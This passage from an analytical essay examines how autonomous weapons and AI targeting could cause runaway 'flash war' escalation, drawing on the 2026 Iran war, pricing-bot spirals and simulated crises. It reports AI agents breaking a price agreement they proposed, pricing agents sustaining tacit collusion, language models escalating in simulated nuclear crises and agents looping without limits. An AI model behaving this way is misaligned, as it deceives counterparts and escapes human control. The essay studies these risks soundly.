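But swarms could also lower *S*₂. An air force with 50 expensive aircraft at two bases may lose most of them in a surprise attack. One with 10,000 cheap drones in garages, trucks and shipping containers would keep enough to hit back, and would lose few pilots. If *S*₁ is 20 and *S*₂ falls from 100 to 40, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. The argument for a first-mover advantage is therefore strongest where a few ships, aircraft or control stations carry or direct the swarm, and weaker where an army scatters its drones. Altmann and Sauer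 do not separate these cases.

Their argument about how easily the weapons spread is stronger. Building a nuclear weapon takes ores, centrifuges and a large state programme. Autonomy is mostly software, which a rival can copy or steal, and much of the hardware comes from civilian industry. They point out that the price of LIDAR, the laser sensor self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings, had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. By their count, the number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. They expected that poorer armies would be able to get crude autonomous weapons, and this has held up well, as the inexpensive commercial computers in Russia's Molniya drones show.

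Such weapons are easy to copy, so an arms race is likely once a leading power deploys them. Easy copying alone does not make the race dangerous, because if both sides acquire similar drones quickly, neither keeps an advantage for long. The risk is greatest while one side is ahead or expects to fall behind, since waiting then means fighting later on worse terms. Altmann and Sauer also warn that the race is likely to outpace any attempt to agree on limits.

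### Speed and hidden autonomy

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later served in the Pentagon, analysed autonomous weapons in his 2019 work "When Speed Kills". According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, he focused on two features of these weapons, which can operate faster and can reduce human control over choices in battle. Speed helps the side that has it, but a country that can win faster can also lose faster, as he pointed out in remarks that the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in *Risky Business*. Fear of losing quickly can lead a government to act early.

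In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a nuclear-armed state that feared losing before it could respond might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, automate more of the launch process, let field commanders fire on their own authority, or plan to strike first. These steps protect the state against sudden defeat but leave less room to correct a mistake. Horowitz and colleagues add that faster reactions might help if only one side had them, because its leaders would have more time to decide. If both sides react at machine speed, neither gains that time and the result could be harmful.

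Autonomy is also difficult to see. During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missile silos in satellite photographs. Altmann and Sauer note that a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical and differ only by a ticked box in the control software. A government therefore has to guess how fast the enemy's weapons will react and whether a person will be able to stop them. A cautious government would assume full autonomy and set its own weapons to match. The other side can't see those settings either, so it has the same reason to assume full autonomy.

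Uncertainty can sometimes make war less likely, because a government that doubts how its own weapons would behave may keep them at home in a crisis. Automation can also reduce the fear of surprise attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that software which sorts large amounts of sensor data could give leaders a nearly live picture of enemy forces and reassure them that no attack is under way. In the first-strike calculation, such a picture would lower *p* whenever the enemy was doing nothing.

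### Confidence in the ability to retaliate

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes the main argument against the idea that competition will push every state into dangerous automation. He argues that whether a nuclear-armed state automates depends heavily on how confident it is that its forces would survive an attack. A confident state gains little from letting software detect attacks or launch missiles and takes on a serious risk of error, so it should prefer to keep people in charge. A state that fears losing its arsenal in the first hour may accept that risk. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to do so.

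The American nuclear policy review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. Russia, by contrast, has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that President Putin presented as a response to American missile defences.

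Russia is also a problem for the theory, because the size of its nuclear arsenal, one of the world's two largest, does not explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear systems. Horowitz argues that Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it makes leaders' perceptions the deciding factor, and outsiders usually learn these only after the leaders have acted. Horowitz presents his argument as a prediction and says there is not yet evidence to settle it. He also expects authoritarian rulers to be more willing to automate, because they distrust their own soldiers.

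Autonomous weapons might weaken the confidence on which his argument depends. Drones and sensors could track the mobile missile launchers and submarines that a state relies on for retaliation. Horowitz doubts they could do this well enough to disarm anyone. A launcher can move between the moment a drone finds it and the moment a missile arrives. Small underwater drones have limited power and range, and radio works badly under water. An attacker would also have to destroy nearly the whole arsenal at about the same time, since a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. These are strong reasons to think a disarming strike would fail, but they may not reassure every government, and a frightened one may raise its alert level because of a capability its enemy does not have.

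Secure nuclear forces also leave room for fighting at lower levels. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are sure that nuclear war would be ruinous, one may feel free to attack just below the nuclear level. A state with an invulnerable submarine fleet could keep software well away from its nuclear weapons and still send autonomous swarms into a disputed strait. Horowitz's argument is mainly about nuclear systems, and he accepts that conventional uses of AI could threaten stability even if states made their nuclear uses as safe as possible.

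## Decision time and whether speed wins wars

Step 1 of the argument, that competition for speed pushes states to let machines decide on attacks, rests on several smaller claims. A force that completes its OODA loop faster than its enemy should win more individual fights, and winning enough fights should win the war. A government that sees a rival speeding up must then speed up too, and because people are the slowest part of the loop, it eventually removes them. The claim about individual fights has fairly good support, but the claim about whole wars has much weaker support, and the 2026 war between the United States and Iran has been a hard test of it.

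### The case for speed

Robert Work's worry about competitors that "go to Terminators" is the usual source for step 1. Horowitz and colleagues report that in October 2016 he said algorithms would make decisions faster than people and push armed conflict to "machine speed". Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) adds his view that intelligent systems would remove some of the uncertainty of war by working through huge amounts of battlefield data. In a remark reposted by WestExec, a Washington consulting firm, Work said that Russia and China both saw AI as the way to "leapfrog" the United States. He wanted Washington to convince the public that it would build only technology to counter theirs, and no lethal autonomous weapons. That position is hard to hold if only fast machines can adequately counter other fast machines.

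Horowitz and colleagues describe how small advantages could add up. An autonomous aircraft might notice and avoid air defences sooner than a pilot would, or predict an opponent's next move in a dogfight. Together, many such advantages could let a whole force operate at a faster pace. There is some evidence for the dogfighting advantage. According to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The essay concludes that whoever reaches "the best decisions first, wins", which does not guarantee victory to a side that makes poor decisions quickly.

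Step 1 requires only that governments believe speed wins wars, and some clearly do. In January 2026, days after the Pentagon released a strategy it called "AI First", the American defence secretary Pete Hegseth told an audience at a SpaceX site to "accelerate like hell". The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* uses the speech as its main example.

### Decision speed and weapon speed

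Software can increase decision speed, which is how fast a side can choose to act, but how long an attack takes also depends on weapon speed, which is how fast the weapons then reach the target. Suppose two forces face each other across 150 kilometres, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait. A human staff needs ten minutes to decide on an attack, and software needs ten seconds.

| Weapon | Travel time | Total if people decide | Total if software decides | Time saved |
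|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 200 km/h | 45 min | 55 min | 45 min 10 s | 18% |
| Cruise missile at 900 km/h | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min 10 s | 49% |
| Missile at 1.7 km/s | 88 s | 11 min 28 s | 1 min 38 s | 86% |
| Laser or cyberattack | almost none | 10 min | 10 s | 98% |

Removing staff from the decision helps the force with very fast missiles a great deal but the force with slow drones only a little. Two limits apply to the last row. Present-day lasers reach only a few kilometres, and a cyberattack arrives at once only if the attacker has already broken into the network, which may take months.

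The defender can also use the attacker's travel time to decide what to do. A government that sees the drones take off has 45 minutes to work out what they are and call the other side. If the drones fly low and its radar picks them up only 20 kilometres away, it has six minutes. For a cruise missile at that distance, it has 80 seconds. Two swarms one kilometre apart, like those in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, could reach each other in 18 seconds even if only one of them moved. The danger of a flash war is therefore greatest where most of the time is spent deciding rather than travelling: at short range, in computer networks, and in fights with lasers or electronic jamming. Automated propaganda campaigns can react to each other just as quickly, though they destroy nothing by themselves.

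Deciding within a second mostly doesn't help in nuclear war. A long-range missile gives warning and takes many minutes to arrive, so a government gains nothing from such a fast decision unless a quicker response would save some of its forces or make its retaliation more effective. If the attack is limited, the government does better to protect its forces and wait. If the enemy is trying to destroy its whole arsenal, retaliation is the main option left, and surviving weapons can carry it out later. Sending bombers into the air and alerting missile defences are useful early steps that a government can reverse. The best use of the remaining minutes is to check the warning against other sensors, which is how people have caught false alarms in the past.

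This reasoning is weaker for a state that doubts its forces would survive. It also assumes that fast fights stay separate from slow ones. If software fighting in computer networks spread into nuclear systems, as in the machine version of Posen's warning, leaders would be much less confident that they could wait before making what should be a slow decision.

### The pace of the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir that combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and another program ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit each one. The user can order the strike from the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It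 Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the campaign's opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reported 5,500 strikes after 11 days. After 38 days, the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets, including over 2,000 for command and control and 1,500 for air defence, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on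 Iran*.

These figures imply that the pace fell quickly, from over 1,000 on the first day to about 450 a day over the next ten days and about 280 a day after that. The counts mix strikes with targets, and some accounts put the total at 13,000 about a week earlier, which would make the later decline gentler. Even so, the first day was exceptional, because the attackers had chosen the date and could prepare their target lists beforehand.

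The daily totals also show how much a force can attack in a day, whereas step 1 is about how soon one side responds to what the other has just done, which is what a flash war depends on. A better measure of reaction is how long intelligence about threats takes to reach aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, credited AI with cutting that time from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

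Cooper said that a human, not Maven, always made the final choice of what to strike. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and critics doubted that officers could check each target properly, even with many of them sharing the work. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, who feared that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

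One strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare puts the toll at more than 170 people, most of them students. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. The building had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. The two explanations are compatible, since somebody failed to update a map and a faster process leaves fewer chances to notice the error.

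### What the pace did and did not achieve

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Cooper said American forces had met their military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But Iran could still hit back, and by 1 April it had struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five Gulf countries, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). The two sides reached a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, but fighting resumed. In July, after two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper urged a halt because his forces had hit most of the available targets, according to *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (Ynet, 2026). A shortage of interceptor missiles also influenced President Trump's decision.

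Two diplomatic efforts had produced only temporary pauses by August, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). In early December the United States was blockading Iranian shipping and Iran was claiming its mines had hit more tankers, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump maintains that the blockade is succeeding. In *The Iran War*, Schmitt (2026) judges that the United States has won nearly every military engagement but is losing the war.

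Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can find another launcher to attack, but it cannot determine whether destroying that launcher will make the enemy accept terms. Faster targeting also uses up missiles faster without replacing them. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) reports that the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the war's first weeks.

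Iran did not have to match this speed to keep fighting. A naval mine can sit in a shipping lane for weeks, and the threat of it can keep tankers away however quickly the other side makes decisions. A slower opponent can choose a kind of war in which decision speed matters less, which weakens the idea that a rival must delegate decisions to machines or lose.

Ukraine offers similar evidence about mass. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. An army that loses drones at that rate depends on its factories at least as much as on its software. The essay also predicts that machine wars will be easier to start and harder to finish, because fear and honour keep people fighting after the machines have fought. Its historical examples are stronger evidence that earlier technologies disappointed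 their promoters than that this one will.

Poor data also limits the value of speed. Brookings (2020) argues that machines can replace human decision-makers where a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but that both conditions are rare in war. Horowitz and colleagues cite VRYAN, a Cold War computer program built to compare the superpowers' strength and warn Soviet leaders when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted what their leaders already believed, so the program returned those beliefs to the leaders as calculations, and a faster computer would only have alarmed them sooner.

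The Iran war is still a poor test of how much speed would matter between equally matched forces. The United States was much stronger than Iran and would probably have won most engagements without Maven, so nobody can say how many victories came from deciding faster. In a war between two navies with similar missiles, the first hour might determine which still had a fleet, even if the war then lasted for years. Armed forces plan for that hour, and fear of losing it may be enough to make them automate.

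That fear applies mainly to defence against weapons that arrive within seconds or a few minutes, where armies already run systems such as Patriot with people only on the loop. For attacks on distant targets, the United States sped up greatly while still requiring a person's final approval, however hurried. Step 1 is therefore well supported for close-range defence and computer networks, but much less so for war as a whole. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it might take several decades for the pace of war to exceed what people can manage.

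### How faster detection could lengthen the time left to leaders

Speed can also work in favour of human control. The time leaders have to think is roughly

*time to think* = *F* − *D* − *R*,

where *F* is how long the enemy's weapon takes to arrive, *D* is how long it takes to detect the attack, identify it and report it, and *R* is how long the response needs to take effect. Take the cruise missile that needs ten minutes to arrive. If detection and reporting take six minutes and getting aircraft off the ground takes three, leaders have one minute. If software cuts those times to one minute and two minutes, they have seven. The missile is no slower, and nobody has let a machine decide anything.

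The gain disappears if the enemy moves its weapons closer or buys faster ones. Even the improved system needs three minutes, so it can respond in time to the missile that arrives in 88 seconds only if somebody authorised the response beforehand. An enemy that learns how much warning its opponent now has may choose such missiles because they leave too little time to respond.

Leaders can also lose the extra decision time by acting early. Horowitz and colleagues cite what Schelling called the premium on haste, the advantage of acting first. If destroying the enemy's launchers before they can fire again is a large advantage, a commander with seven minutes to decide will feel pressure to decide in one. When both sides have the faster system, each knows that the other could act on its warning within seconds, and that it might be hit during the extra minutes. Those minutes remain useful if both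 sides have a second-strike capability.

Cutting *R* has another drawback in nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues note that a launch procedure with fewer steps gives leaders longer to decide, but also leaves fewer points at which someone could stop a launch ordered by mistake. Cutting *D* doesn't have this drawback as long as the added minutes are used to check whether the attack is real.

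## How opposing autonomous systems could drive each other on

Step 2 of the argument is that opposing systems can drive each other on in ways nobody can test beforehand. This requires that the systems react to each other strongly enough for an exchange to grow, and that their designers cannot find this out in time. Two simple programs have already caused a runaway rise in prices at an online bookshop. The claim that such interactions cannot be tested beforehand has better support now than when Scharre, Altmann and Sauer first made it, and most of that support comes from experiments with pricing software.

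### When an exchange grows

A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker squeals because each pass through the amplifier returns the sound a little louder. In engineering, the loop gain is the factor by which one full pass multiplies the signal. The same arithmetic applies to two forces that answer each other's attacks. The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real weapon.

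Suppose an eastern drone swarm attacks. The western swarm answers at *a* times the strength of that attack, and the eastern swarm then replies at *b* times the strength of the western answer. Strength could mean the number of shots fired. One full round has multiplied the original attack by *ab*, which is the loop gain. If both sides keep to these ratios, the strength after *n* rounds is

*I*ₙ = *I*₀ × (*ab*)ⁿ,

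where *I*₀ is the strength of the first attack.

| Western reply (*a*) | Eastern reply (*b*) | Loop gain (*ab*) | Strength after 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.32 | 112 times the first attack |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.04 | 1.9 times |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.11 times |

With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.1, the exchange exceeds 100 times its original strength in the 17th round. This takes 34 seconds if each round lasts two seconds, but nearly three hours if officers on both sides deliberate and each round lasts ten minutes. The length of a round affects how long people have to notice and change the ratios, but not whether the exchange grows.

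With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1.1 the exchange dies out, so one restrained side can be enough, provided its restraint outweighs the other side's excess. If the eastern swarm replies with 1.3 times what it receives, the exchange grows slowly even though the western swarm answers with less than it receives. An exchange that dies out can still be destructive. At a gain of 0.88, all the attacks by both sides add up to 15 times the first one.

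Small errors of perception can push the gain above 1. Suppose both governments program their swarms to reply at 95% of the strength of each attack, which gives a gain of 0.90. If the sensors on both sides overestimate incoming attacks by 10%, each reply is really 1.045 times as strong as the attack it answers, and the gain is 1.09. The attacks then grow stronger, although neither government decided to escalate.

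The model is simplified. Swarms run out of drones, so no exchange can grow at a fixed rate for long. Few weapons would respond in exact proportion to an attack, and the values of *a* and *b* for real weapons are unknown.

### The textbook that cost $23.7 million

Both ratios are known in the real case of the two booksellers whose programs raised the price of a fly genetics book in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked them out by checking the book's Amazon page repeatedly, as he explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post preserved by the AI Incident Database. A researcher in his laboratory had wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

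Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore raised the price by about 27%, doubling it roughly every three days. Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a markup.

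Profnath was the restrained side because it undercut bordeebook every day, but the price still rose. To stop the rise, it would have had to charge less than 79% of bordeebook's price.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97. From there, the two pricing rules would need about 51 rounds to reach $23.7 million again. Those rounds would take about seven weeks at one a day, or less than two minutes at one every two seconds.

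Altmann and Sauer cite the book to show that runaway interactions between algorithms happen in practice. They note that this one did no damage, since nobody bought a copy at that price. The price could run away easily because a listed price can rise without limit and neither program had what Eisen called a "sanity check". According to *Institutional AI* (2026), sellers on Amazon and other large platforms use automated pricing widely, so programs constantly compete with each other. Textbooks priced in the millions are still rare, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that most pairs of rules have a gain of 1 or less, or contain a cap.

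### Two swarms in a crisis

In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, two swarms are close together in a crisis, and their software can respond to a sign of attack by evading or firing. A sudden evasive manoeuvre may look like an attack to the other side, so a loop of escalation can begin before anyone fires.

Suppose an eastern drone swerves because sunlight on the water looked like a rocket flame. The western software detects the swerve and spreads its drones out to make them harder to hit. The eastern software may classify this as preparation for an attack from several directions. Within a few seconds both sides have evidence of an attack, created partly by the other side's reactions.

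Loop gain describes these manoeuvres fairly well but the shooting that follows rather badly. Altmann and Sauer call each side's position "use-them-or-lose-them", because drones that hold their fire may not survive to fire later. A side in that position has little reason to answer one shot with 1.2 shots. It has a reason to send all its drones at once, which leaves it none for a further response. The result would be a sudden battle, limited in size by the number of drones within range, rather than the steady growth in the model.

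For the fighting to spread, other forces have to react as well. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which this happens. Governments program red lines into their drone fleets, and leaders tighten the rules during negotiations to look tough. Each automated counterattack goes further than the intrusion that provoked it and so crosses a deeper red line on the other side. Leaders who want to reverse the process struggle to do so and fear looking weak. The scenario isn't evidence that governments would write such rules, but it illustrates how a clash could spread beyond the swarms if both sides' instructions required larger responses to larger intrusions.

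The swarms' designers could also prevent the loop by having drones back away from anything ambiguous. Whether they would depends on what a side loses by backing away. In a disputed strait, it might lose the position it sent the swarm to hold.

### Experiments with interacting AI agents

Economists can run experiments on rival pricing programs that nobody can run on real enemy swarms. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which two sellers offer the same product and buyers always take the cheaper one. Rivals in such a market should undercut each other until the price is close to cost. The study tested every pairing of seven standard learning programs, including each program against a copy of itself, for up to ten million rounds.

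In 25 of the 28 pairings, the price ended near the competitive level. One exception was a method called UCB, which kept prices close to the maximum when it met a copy of itself. The other two involved PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. With PPO, the price ended near the competitive level against its own copy and four other programs, so testing it against only those five would have given no warning about the remaining two. The outcome depended on the pair, and examining either program alone would not have revealed it.

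Bichler and colleagues then replaced some of the programs with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The result depended on how they connected the model to the market. Prices stayed high when two agents each set a price every round and saw the full record of their rival's prices. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the agents saw only a summary and chose a spread of possible prices once every 25 rounds. In some mixed pairings, one agent held a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot judge such an agent from its model and instructions alone.

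The results on pricing agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) give reasons to doubt that two military systems would settle into mutual restraint without any agreement. High prices are a form of restraint, because they mean that neither seller is undercutting the other. Two similar agents that valued long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The margin fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit and to 7% when one had less data about the market. Against an older type of learning program it was between 2% and 8%, and with five sellers it was 3%. A difference in the size of the two models had almost no effect.

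Opposing armies resemble the pairs in which restraint was weak, because different organisations build their systems with different aims and each side hides its data from the other. Undercutting also does limited harm, since it stops at the competitive price, while a battle between swarms has no comparable limit. Agents can break even an explicit agreement. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs let AI models run competing vending machines and email each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

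Some exchanges between agents neither grow nor die out. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own email accounts and access to a chat server, and tried four times to start an endless loop. In one attempt, the agent sensibly stopped after a few minutes. In another, an agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself for about six minutes. In the attempt that worked, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question, and they kept going for at least nine days. The exchange used up computing time but did not get more intense, because its gain was about 1.

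Missing limits like those in the booksellers' programs seem to be common. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a search of real agent software for loops that could run forever. Of the cases found, 69% were repeated attempts, repeated tool use or conversations between agents, all without a limit.

Restraint by one side may also change how the other side behaves. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 consistently announced restraint and then showed it. It lost all four such games against the other two models, and Payne thinks they escalated because they trusted it to hold back. In terms of the mathematical model, *b* is not fixed and may rise when the other side lowers *a*. Across all the games, opponents stepped down after only 25% of 268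 nuclear-level actions.

These results transfer only partly to weapons. Both sides in Payne's games chose their moves at the same time, so neither was reacting to the other within a turn, and the models were playing heads of government in games that always produced a winner. The results still weaken the reassuring interpretation of *a* = 0.8, because a restrained reply stops an exchange only if the opponent doesn't treat it as an opportunity.

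### Why nobody can test the enemy's system

Sauer (2016) wrote in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that the interaction of two adversaries' swarms could never be "trained, tested, nor truly foreseen". Testing can still help, since an air force can simulate thousands of encounters with its best guess at the enemy's secret software. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that systems that pass every test alone could still fail catastrophically together. PPO's results against different rivals are a harmless example of the same problem.

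Besides being secret, an enemy's software can change. The enemy can update its drones overnight, and a system that learns in use may behave differently in the tenth week of a crisis than in the first. Scharre warns that the enemy will also try to mislead, for instance by sending false sensor data. It can keep its drones slow and restrained on peacetime patrols and save other settings for war. Recordings of those patrols would then make a simulation less accurate while giving its designers more confidence in it.

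Even a long series of tests without a failure can't rule out rare failures. If a system fails in a share *p* of encounters, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 simulated encounters without an uncontrolled exchange, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. Drones that pass each other 100 times a day would have 10,000 encounters in 100 days, and at that rate three of them, on average, would lead to an uncontrolled exchange.

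The 0.03% applies only to the opponent as the engineers modelled it. Suppose they are 90% sure that their model is good, and that if it is wrong the real failure rate is 1%. The overall rate is then up to

0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.127%,

and nearly four fifths of it comes from the case they did not simulate. Running a million simulations instead of 10,000 lowers the total only to about 0.1%. More computing power cannot reduce it further, because what is missing is knowledge of the enemy. The 90% and the 1% are guesses too, and no amount of simulation can check them.

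The problem is worse for language models because they respond to an almost unlimited range of situations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no method currently exists to verify whether an advanced model in military use would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Red teams, captured weapons and cautious rules

Armed forces can still reduce their ignorance through red-teaming, in which a group plays the enemy and tries to make a system misbehave. Shapira and colleagues point out that one concrete example is often enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas thousands of successful runs cannot show that it is safe. Their own loop appeared only on the fourth attempt. A red team can also challenge the assumptions behind a simulation, which stay the same each time it runs.

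Red teams are most useful for measuring *a*. Western testers can provoke their own swarm with false radar signals, swerving drones and near misses, record how strongly it responds, and find out whether a harmless act ever makes it fire. They cannot measure *b* this way because they do not know how the eastern swarm would respond. A red team that shares its own side's assumptions about the enemy may also never try what the enemy would do.

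Captured weapons, such as the Zaporizhzhia drone with its unencrypted computer module, give some information about *b*, because engineers can replace part of their guess with the recovered code. But this information goes out of date with the next software update, and an enemy that knows it has lost a drone has a reason to issue one. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that a recovered program is also of limited use without the settings and data links it had in service, because the same model behaved differently depending on what information it received and how often it had to act.

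A cautious response rule needs the least knowledge of the enemy. If planners think the other side will never answer at more than 1.5 times the strength of an attack, they can keep the loop gain below 1 by holding their own replies below two-thirds of the strength of each attack. They need only an upper limit for *b*, which they can set pessimistically. But an enemy that discovers the rule can attack a little harder each time and count on a weak answer, as happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's games. Scharre would call this behavioural hacking.

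Planners could reduce this drawback by making the rule depend on the kind of event. A swarm could hold fire after manoeuvres, radar contact or unexplained flashes, but answer a hit at full strength. An enemy would then gain little from testing its restraint, and the chain of false signs in Altmann and Sauer's scenario would end before the first shot. If a drone did fire by mistake, the rule would not stop the escalation that followed. A real surprise attack would also destroy some drones before the rest fired back. A government can estimate that loss calmly in peacetime but may be unwilling to accept it in a crisis.

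## Normal accidents in military automation

A flash war could begin with a mistake by one side, which may not fully understand its own software and cannot test the enemy's. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether careful people can run complicated, dangerous machines without serious accidents. Their theories can be tested against two well-documented cases from 2003, in which American missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

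### Perrow's theory

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. His normal accident theory calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the operators don't expect and often can't see. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can stop it. A nuclear power plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to see what is going wrong.

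Perrow's reasoning was partly about organisations. Complex systems need people on the spot who have the time and freedom to work out problems that no manual describes, while tightly coupled systems need immediate, rehearsed responses. He thought no organisation could fully provide both at once.

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open. Its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

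The relief valve that let a third of the water around the reactor core escape was itself a safety device. Each added safeguard can fail in its own way and gives operators one more thing to misread. According to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, autonomous weapons are likely to be both complex and tightly coupled. The report argues that pairing them with human operators would probably not be enough to prevent accidents, because automation can leave the operator with more work and a poorer grasp of what is happening.

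### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot keeps a person in the loop in its semi-automatic mode, but only on the loop in its automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. The US Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but it grew confident after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. It then reduced the crews' training and experience.

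At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Tornado's flight path met its software's very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which asks an aircraft for a coded reply. The Tornado did not answer. Its encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

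The battery could also have checked for an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, as their training and rules allowed, and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

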